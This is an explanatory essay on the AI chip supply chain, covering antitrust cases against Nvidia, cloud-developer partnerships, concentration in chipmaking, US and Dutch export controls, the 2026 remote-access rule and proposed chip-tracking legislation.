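American officials were reportedly concerned that Nvidia penalised buyers who also used competitors' chips. They asked whether customers who bought complete systems got better prices or earlier deliveries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia is building a shield of concentrated power*. Nvidia acknowledged favouring customers it thought would use the chips quickly. This is a reasonable way to keep chips out of warehouses during a shortage, but it also favours companies that already have buildings and electricity. To prove discrimination, officials would need to compare customers who were equally ready to install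 their orders.

Nvidia's financing could be a second target for competition law. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's schemes to help neoclouds buy chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. In November, *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report of three Justice Department proceedings that could involve Nvidia, one of them about antitrust. When reporters asked about Hugging Face, the department declined to comment but said it would keep prioritising the "advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

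The French case grew out of an inquiry into cloud computing. In 2024 the French authority warned that the AI industry depended on CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs and that works only with them. Umberto Berkani, who leads the authority's investigations, said in July 2026 that the Nvidia case was nearing its end (Stanciuc, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026). The authority also co-hosted a G7 competition summit on AI's key inputs in Paris on 4 December (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

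China has gone furthest because it attached seven conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. The public conditions require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors' hardware. Nvidia says China's preliminary finding against it concerns its compliance with US export controls, which force it to sell weaker chips in China. If so, Nvidia may be unable to satisfy both governments.

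Two of the seven conditions are secret. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval. He did not identify the technology, and Nvidia declined to comment. If his account is right, China used merger review to influence where an American company kept its technology, which has little to do with protecting competition.

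### Partnerships and market studies

FTC staff published a report in January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to the OECD's summary, the report raised three concerns: the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costlier for the developers to switch clouds, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. These were risks for the FTC to watch, and the report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

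Partnerships have also helped create Nvidia's and Google's largest independent customers. Anthropic could not have grown as it did without computing capacity from Amazon and Google. Banning cloud companies from investing in developers would have removed a conflict of interest, but there might now be fewer frontier developers. A narrower rule could allow the investment but forbid exclusive supply terms. The CMA has counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving the same group of large technology companies, so reviewing each one would take a lot of work.

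The OECD's 2025 study of the whole supply chain, from chips to data centres, recommends that authorities hire technical experts, look closely at partnerships across different layers, and make merger rules flexible enough to cover purchases of young competitors. At the time, no authority appeared to have done a market study specifically on AI chips. South Korea had studied AI more broadly, with an emphasis on cloud services, and found no clear evidence of illegal conduct.

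Growth and falling prices in the market for models make harm to developers harder to prove. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent. Most of the 47 are not frontier developers, but a company accused of blocking entry would cite the increase. An authority would have to show that more developers would have reached the frontier if suppliers had behaved differently, and there is little data on companies that never got enough chips.

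### Is concentration in chipmaking efficient?

Some researchers were calling for authorities to act before any of these investigations began. *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, both affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that competition authorities should pay more attention to AI hardware. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, published a similar argument in *Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and former FTC adviser Sarah Myers West. The report described a supply chain in which one or a few companies monopolise key steps, and suggested separating the ownership of chips, clouds and AI models. Advocates of early action say that competition cases take years, and that authorities waited too long with search engines and social media.

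*Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), makes the opposing case that concentration mostly reflects the cost and difficulty of making advanced chips. Companies compete for each new node and must commit tens of billions of dollars before they know whether the process will work or customers will come. High profits reward the winners for that risk and pay for the next attempt. ICLE expects that if regulators capped those profits or broke up the companies, innovation would slow and fewer companies would be willing to try. Google, which depends on TSMC to make its TPUs, has listed ICLE among the outside groups it supports.

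ICLE is right that a low number of chipmakers proves little by itself. In the earlier cost example, a company with five full fabs made wafers for a third less than a company with one. Splitting the larger company into five would raise costs without adding a fab, and each part would have to pay for its own research. But ICLE also says that TSMC has spent 30 to 50 percent of revenue on capital investment since 2009 and that research often takes another 40 to 60 percent. These figures can't both be right, because together they would leave almost nothing for production. ICLE's own white paper puts TSMC's research spending at $6.4 billion in 2024, about 7 percent of revenue.

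The claim that each new node gives challengers a fresh chance to take the lead fits memory better than logic. Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM revenue in a year and may have overtaken SK Hynix. In logic, TSMC took the lead from Intel at around the 7 nanometre node and has kept it through 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. Samsung introduced a new transistor design before TSMC did but still lost customers because of its low yields. Challengers can compete at each node, but only two remain, and TSMC starts with more customers and experience.

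ICLE's argument also covers little of what authorities are investigating, because it concerns manufacturing and the open cases are about Nvidia, which owns no fabs. Designing a leading-edge chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while a fab and its process cost tens of billions. Nvidia's position depends more on its software, its product quality and the supply it has reserved than on high fixed costs. If Nvidia did threaten to delay a customer's GPUs for buying from AMD, TSMC's high fixed costs can't justify the threat.

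The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom the OECD cites, offer a better argument for patience. They point out that a company with a strong position in one layer of the AI industry wants the other layers to be cheap and competitive. Google and Amazon, for instance, design chips partly to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Hagiu and Wright think at least seven large companies may compete in several layers. This could happen without regulators' help, though all seven would still need TSMC.

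### Can antitrust reach foreign chipmakers?

Competition authorities regularly apply their laws to foreign companies that sell in their markets. Akimitsu's claim that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they are in foreign or state hands is therefore too strong as a claim about jurisdiction. Between 1998 and 2002, for example, the largest DRAM makers coordinated their prices. The United States fined South Korea's Samsung $300 million and Hynix $185 million, and Germany's Infineon $160 million. Samsung executives received prison sentences. The European Commission later fined nine companies a total of €331 million, while Micron escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Samsung, Micron and Hynix's successor now make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

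Competition authorities can also review mergers that involve foreign companies. In 2015 the US Justice Department rejected the proposed remedies for a $29 billion merger between Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron, the two largest makers of chip equipment other than lithography machines. The companies gave up the merger, according to *Antitrust Pressure Builds Across the AI Chip Supply Chain*. In March 2025 South Korea approved the merger of two American suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Ansys, on condition that they sell parts of their businesses. ASML is foreign to American regulators, but it is based in the European Union, so the European Commission has direct authority over it.

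Akimitsu is more convincing in saying that a merger review cannot create a second lithography company. Nikon and Canon failed to bring EUV machines to market, and no public evidence suggests that ASML broke the law to stop them. The OECD notes that ASML did buy a supplier of light sources and a 24.9 percent stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. An authority could in theory require those businesses to supply a competitor, but there is currently almost no competitor to supply. Antitrust law can also do little about a mineral refinery that a foreign government controls.

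TSMC is subject to American and European competition law, but a case against it would be difficult. It makes chips only for other companies, so it has little reason to shut out a chip designer. Taiwan's delegation to the OECD roundtable said that this business model and TSMC's cautious approach to expansion could matter in judging its incentives. Building too few fabs is normally legal, however much it harms AI developers, unless a company agrees with its competitors to do so.

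### Which remedies would make room for more developers?

A competition remedy can raise the ceiling given earlier on the number of frontier developers, sK/k, by increasing the world's compute, K, or the share of it that developers can obtain, s. A remedy that only makes chips cheaper has much less effect.

Breaking up a cartel is the clearest way to increase K. In the earlier pricing example, three suppliers acting as a cartel would sell the monopoly quantity of 40 units at a price of 60. Under Cournot competition, they would sell 60 units at a price of 40, but only if they had the capacity to make the extra units. The HBM makers are short of cleanrooms, and there is no public evidence that they are colluding, so the main use of cartel law now is to deter them from agreeing to build fewer fabs. Blocking a merger between Samsung's and Intel's foundries, if the companies ever proposed one,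 could also protect future supply.

A duty to treat customers equally would change who gets chips. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed such duties for dominant suppliers, like those telephone monopolies have had. The OECD doubts that regulators could easily define a "fair" price in an industry with such large research costs. Equal treatment can also leave fewer developers able to compete during a shortage. Suppose 15 developers each need 10,000 accelerators and suppliers have 100,000. Equal shares would give each developer about 6,700, too few for any of them to compete, whereas filling ten orders and refusing five would let ten compete. Suppliers could avoid the problem by filling each order completely through a fair queue, but someone would still have to decide who goes first.

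Authorities could also limit how much capacity one company reserves. That might help AMD or a new chip designer, which would give AI developers more suppliers to choose from. A limit would not add wafers and could reduce future supply, because memory makers and TSMC want firm commitments before they build. Authorities could also ban exclusivity terms in Nvidia's financing of neoclouds, which would give the neoclouds' customers more choice. But banning the financing itself could leave small developers with fewer places to rent chips.

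Separating cloud companies from AI developers would put more compute on the open market. Google DeepMind would have to bid for chips it now gets from its parent. But OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid most newcomers, so the chips might move between existing developers. Google might also invest less in TPUs if it could no longer use them for its own models.

Price cuts imposed by a regulator would help least. If Nvidia charged 30 percent less, a data centre would cost about 20 percent less, because Nvidia's hardware makes up two thirds of the cost. But the number of chips would stay the same, so cloud companies that rent to the highest bidder would keep most of the saving. Nvidia would also have less money for new designs and supply commitments.

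Rules against exclusivity, and software that makes it easier to switch chips, would do more good after the shortage ends, when Nvidia's competitors have chips to sell. TSMC's C.C. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. Competition cases are slow, so a ruling on Nvidia's conduct that survived its appeals might arrive at about the time the shortage ends.

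## How governments use the few chipmakers to regulate AI

Export officials have done far more than competition authorities to decide who gets AI chips. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to send the fastest accelerators to China. Since 19 November 2026, it has also restricted renting such chips to Chinese companies in other countries. Officials can stop most sales they object to by imposing rules on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They find it much harder to learn what a buyer does with a chip once it is running.

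### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier for governments to regulate than data, algorithms or researchers. The first is that it is detectable, because large training runs need so much electricity and equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a cluster of 100,000 current GPUs draws about ten times that. Satellite images usually show the buildings that house such clusters, though a determined owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. The images don't show what the computers are doing, and most large data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

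Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Published methods are much harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, while they have no such measure for researchers' talent. These properties are easier to use because few firms make the chips, so a regulator tracing them can start with a few companies' order records.

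A trained model is much harder to control than the chips used to train it, because one copy runs on a few chips and anyone who steals the weights can copy them. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate the development of leading models as well as their use, since rules on use may come too late for a dangerous model that has leaked. The argument is weaker for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, outperformed people at its task with far less compute than leading general models use, so a dangerous specialised model could stay below any compute threshold meant for large training runs.

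### What a government can see and block at each step

| Step | What the company can see | What a government can block | Main jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Which fab bought each machine | Machines, spare parts, servicing | Netherlands; US through American parts |
| Logic fabs | Designer, wafers ordered, die size | Production for a particular designer | Taiwan, South Korea or US; US also through tools and software |
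| High-bandwidth memory | Buyer, number of stacks | Memory sales | South Korea and US |
| Packaging | Finished accelerators, transistors in each | Completion of a chip | Mostly Taiwan; US through tools and software |
| Chip design | First buyer, quantity | Sales, support, software updates | Mostly US |
| Data centres | Location, power, number of chips | Construction, chip imports | Host country; US through re-export rules |
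| Cloud services | Customer, chips used, hours | A customer's access | Host country and the cloud company's home country |

Akimitsu takes two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state with authority over a central company can deny others what that company supplies (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from its business (the panopticon effect). In the chip supply chain, the companies that give governments the most power to block others tend to know the least about how the chips will be used. A fab that can't buy scanners may be unable to make advanced chips for years, but ASML, which sells the scanners, doesn't know whether a given one will print phone processors or AI accelerators. A cloud company knows which customer is using 10,000 GPUs and can cut it off at once, but that customer may find another provider.

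### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American law covers an Nvidia accelerator shipped from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a data centre in China, even if it never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, requires an exporter of any nationality to get a licence for an AI chip if the chip is fast enough to be on the control list, American tools or software helped to produce it, and the destination or buyer is restricted. American tools almost certainly helped, because every leading-edge fab uses American machines to deposit, etch or inspect layers. A foreign chipmaker that ignored the rule would risk losing the American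 tools, parts and software that keep its fabs running.

The Bureau also uses foundries as checkpoints. Under a rule from January 2025, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted accelerator unless the designer has approval or an acceptable company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion and a recent phone processor about 20 billion, so the count separates the two fairly well. The Bureau issued the rule after dies made by TSMC were found in Huawei's accelerators. In November 2026 it narrowed the exceptions for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

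### The Dutch government and ASML

The United States needed the Netherlands' help to restrict exports of lithography machines to China. After American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. The company kept selling China older DUV machines, including models good enough for 7 nanometre chips.

The first American controls in October 2022 did not stop those sales. In March 2023 the Netherlands announced that ASML would need licences to export its more advanced DUV machines, and the requirement took effect that September. A month later the United States claimed authority over some exports of two older models because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing exports of those models itself, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government for these licences instead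 of the American government.

Chinese chipmakers had almost a year between the first American controls and the first Dutch requirement, and almost two years before the Dutch rules covered the older models. They used the time to buy machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and about 41 percent in 2024. Many of those machines were for ordinary chips, but the delay shows that a control can be much less effective when it depends on two governments acting together, even if only one company makes the machines.

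### From the first controls to H200 sales

Morrison Foerster describes American policy since 2022 as a steady expansion "in fits and starts".

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | Wider limits that cover chips Nvidia had slowed down for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
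| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule published, with licensing tiers for the whole world and controls on some model weights |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the government |
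| January 2026 | Commerce Department starts reviewing H200 exports to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect; diffusion rule formally rescinded |

The limits on chips use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

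$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832.$$

The 2022 limit was a TPP of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The H20's TPP is only 2,368, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running trained models. A precise limit is easy to enforce, but chip designers also know exactly what they may sell under it.

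The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. It now allows H200 sales to China case by case, although the chip has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. This leaves China one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The buyer's government can also influence sales. After American officials allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

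### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that couldn't import accelerators could still rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, to close this gap.

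The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers compute provided to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs a licence then. Data centres, foundries and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers.

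"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, or 300 Blackwell GPUs, which fill slightly more than four racks. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is very low for a company that wants to train a frontier model. The Bureau also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting one large system across several buildings.

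The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online. Officials consider these systems less dangerous, but to apply the exemption, the Bureau has to know whether a group of GPUs is ranking videos or training a language model. Chip sales records don't contain that information, so the Bureau has to rely on data-centre operators and their customers for it.

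Companies now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule is already law, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the Bureau could still amend it. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence.

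### What the controls have achieved

The controls have surely helped keep China's share of the world's AI compute at about a tenth. Their effect on models is less clear, since Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on average. Chinese developers might have been closer behind with more chips, but the gap may also reflect the far larger sums American companies have invested.

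SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips also reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An eight-chip H100 server uses 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power the servers for almost 1.2 million H100s, not far below the 1.6 million H100 equivalents that China probably had running at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the chips were of several kinds and some may have arrived in 2026 or before the rules covered them. But if evasion is on anything like this scale, the controls raise China's costs and cause delays more than they keep chips out.

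The US government is still enforcing its chip export controls. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Nash also reports that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Any estimate of the controls' effect has to count these approved sales separately from chips that evaded the controls.

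The remote-access rule is too new to judge. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared. The firm expects that Chinese developers may train more models at home and use data centres abroad to run finished ones.

### Reporting and customer checks at home

Governments could use the same properties of compute to regulate developers in their own countries. The main American attempt, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, told companies to report large computing clusters, notify the government before training the largest models, and share the results of safety tests. It also called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. Sastry and colleagues compare these "know your customer" checks to how website hosts can help authorities shut down an illegal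 drug market.

The order's reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made regular reporting permanent. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule are now law, but they are meant to identify Chinese ownership, and their size threshold is about 1 percent of the order's. Officials learn little from them about what American developers are training in the United States.

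Some laws in force use compute as a threshold without involving chipmakers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 sets safety and reporting duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under both laws, developers calculate their own training compute and report themselves, so the number of chipmakers would have little effect on how the laws work.

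Sastry and colleagues also discuss ideas that no government has adopted for AI chips, including an international chip registry. A chip could require a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely, and could slow down or stop if the licence expired. Several parties could also share control of a training run, just as some nuclear weapons take two people to unlock. They warn that a remote off switch would attract hackers and could give whoever controls it enormous power. They would consider such measures only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high.

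### The Chip Security Act and two other bills

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. One option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server receives the answer after t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where c is the speed of light. An answer within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. A chip in Malaysia could pass that test with a server in Singapore, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled the chip, because networks cause delays too. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can extract, or another machine could answer for it.

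Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet its requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already offers customers a tool for monitoring their chips in different data centres, which could indicate which country a chip is in. However, that tool is for cooperative customers, so it doesn't have to work against smugglers trying to evade tracking.

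The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Random inspections would solve the problem, and the bill seems to let the department order them.

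Two other bills are moving through Congress with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking equipment and would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Congress had moved to put all three into the annual defence bill.

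Lawmakers told The Straits Times that espionage allegations involving Nvidia had made the three chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed to be added to the defence bill. None had become law by 5 December, but they have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

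### Do few suppliers make regulation easy?

A government with few companies to regulate also depends on those companies. Nvidia ran a $10 million lobbying campaign to sell more chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes in the October quarter. A small chip designer would gain far less from changing the same rule and might not lobby. Legislators also need technical advice, and they have few companies to ask besides the one they want to regulate.

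The payments for H20 and H200 sales also give the US government a conflict of interest. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China on the announced terms, the government would receive $2.5 billion. It therefore earns more when it allows more sales, though the officials who decide on the licences may ignore that money.

Foreign governments can refuse to help, or help late, as the Dutch example shows. China also controls part of the supply chain: it produces nearly all gallium and has required export licences for it since 2023. If the United States cuts off chips and China responds by cutting off minerals, both lose supplies they can't quickly replace. A state with authority over a key supplier therefore has power over others in the chain, but every state in the chain has some reason to use that power cautiously.

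Controls also encourage the countries they target to build substitutes. Sastry and colleagues list this as a side effect, along with lost revenue for chip companies in democracies. Huawei's orders to SMIC are one example. China's work on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory might have happened anyway, since the government wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but the controls made it much more urgent. Such a control may work best in its first years and then lose force as the lack of access leads the target country to develop substitutes.

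The most basic difficulty is that chipmakers know little about how their chips are used. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it didn't stop Huawei's orders through intermediaries in time. Nvidia knows who first buys its GPUs but not necessarily who rents them. Even the cloud company may see only that a customer is using 10,000 GPUs at full load, unless it inspects the work. Customers have good reasons to object to inspection, which could expose private data and trade secrets.

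Better training methods make compute a less reliable sign of danger each year. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds annually, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep catching that ability, which would cover many more developers, or raise it to catch only the best models. Sastry and colleagues think compute controls will remain useful for the frontier as long as the best models keep needing more chips. They also see a risk in training methods that need less communication, because developers could split a run among smaller data centres that are harder to notice.

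### More chipmakers and less control

More chipmakers could give developers more chips and more suppliers, but would also give regulators more companies to watch. Suppose each chipmaker has an independent 5 percent chance each year of supplying a banned customer, by mistake or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is 5 percent with one chipmaker, 14 percent with three, and 40 percent with ten. The number of chips supplied matters too, and a dominant company like TSMC can supply a very large number by mistake.

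For export controls, a new chipmaker's location and the origin of its tools matter more than the number of chipmakers. Samsung and Intel could double their output of accelerators without weakening American controls much, because both use ASML's scanners and American equipment. Rapidus is in Japan, which has its own controls on chipmaking tools. If Musk's companies run Terafab and keep all its chips, there may be no sale for officials to license, but the plant would be in Texas, where the US government could regulate it directly. SMIC is different because it can sell to the customers that the controls are meant to cut off.

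The trade-off between supporting more AI developers and keeping government control over chipmaking is fairly mild while every new leading-edge chipmaker needs ASML. More fabs in allied countries would raise the number of developers that the world's chips can support, and the Dutch and American governments would keep their veto over ASML's machines. The trade-off would become severe if China mass-produced working EUV machines. Chinese developers would get many more chips, and some developers elsewhere might buy them too, but the Dutch and American governments would lose the strongest control in the supply chain.

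Controls can also make the AI industry more concentrated. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American hyperscaler can bring into Malaysia without one, so a start-up there is more likely to rent from the hyperscaler. Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will probably go to other customers, and the largest American developers can pay the most for them. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and customer checks over more business. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls regularly, which would spare many small users. But a new frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, so a sensible exemption for small users would not cover it.
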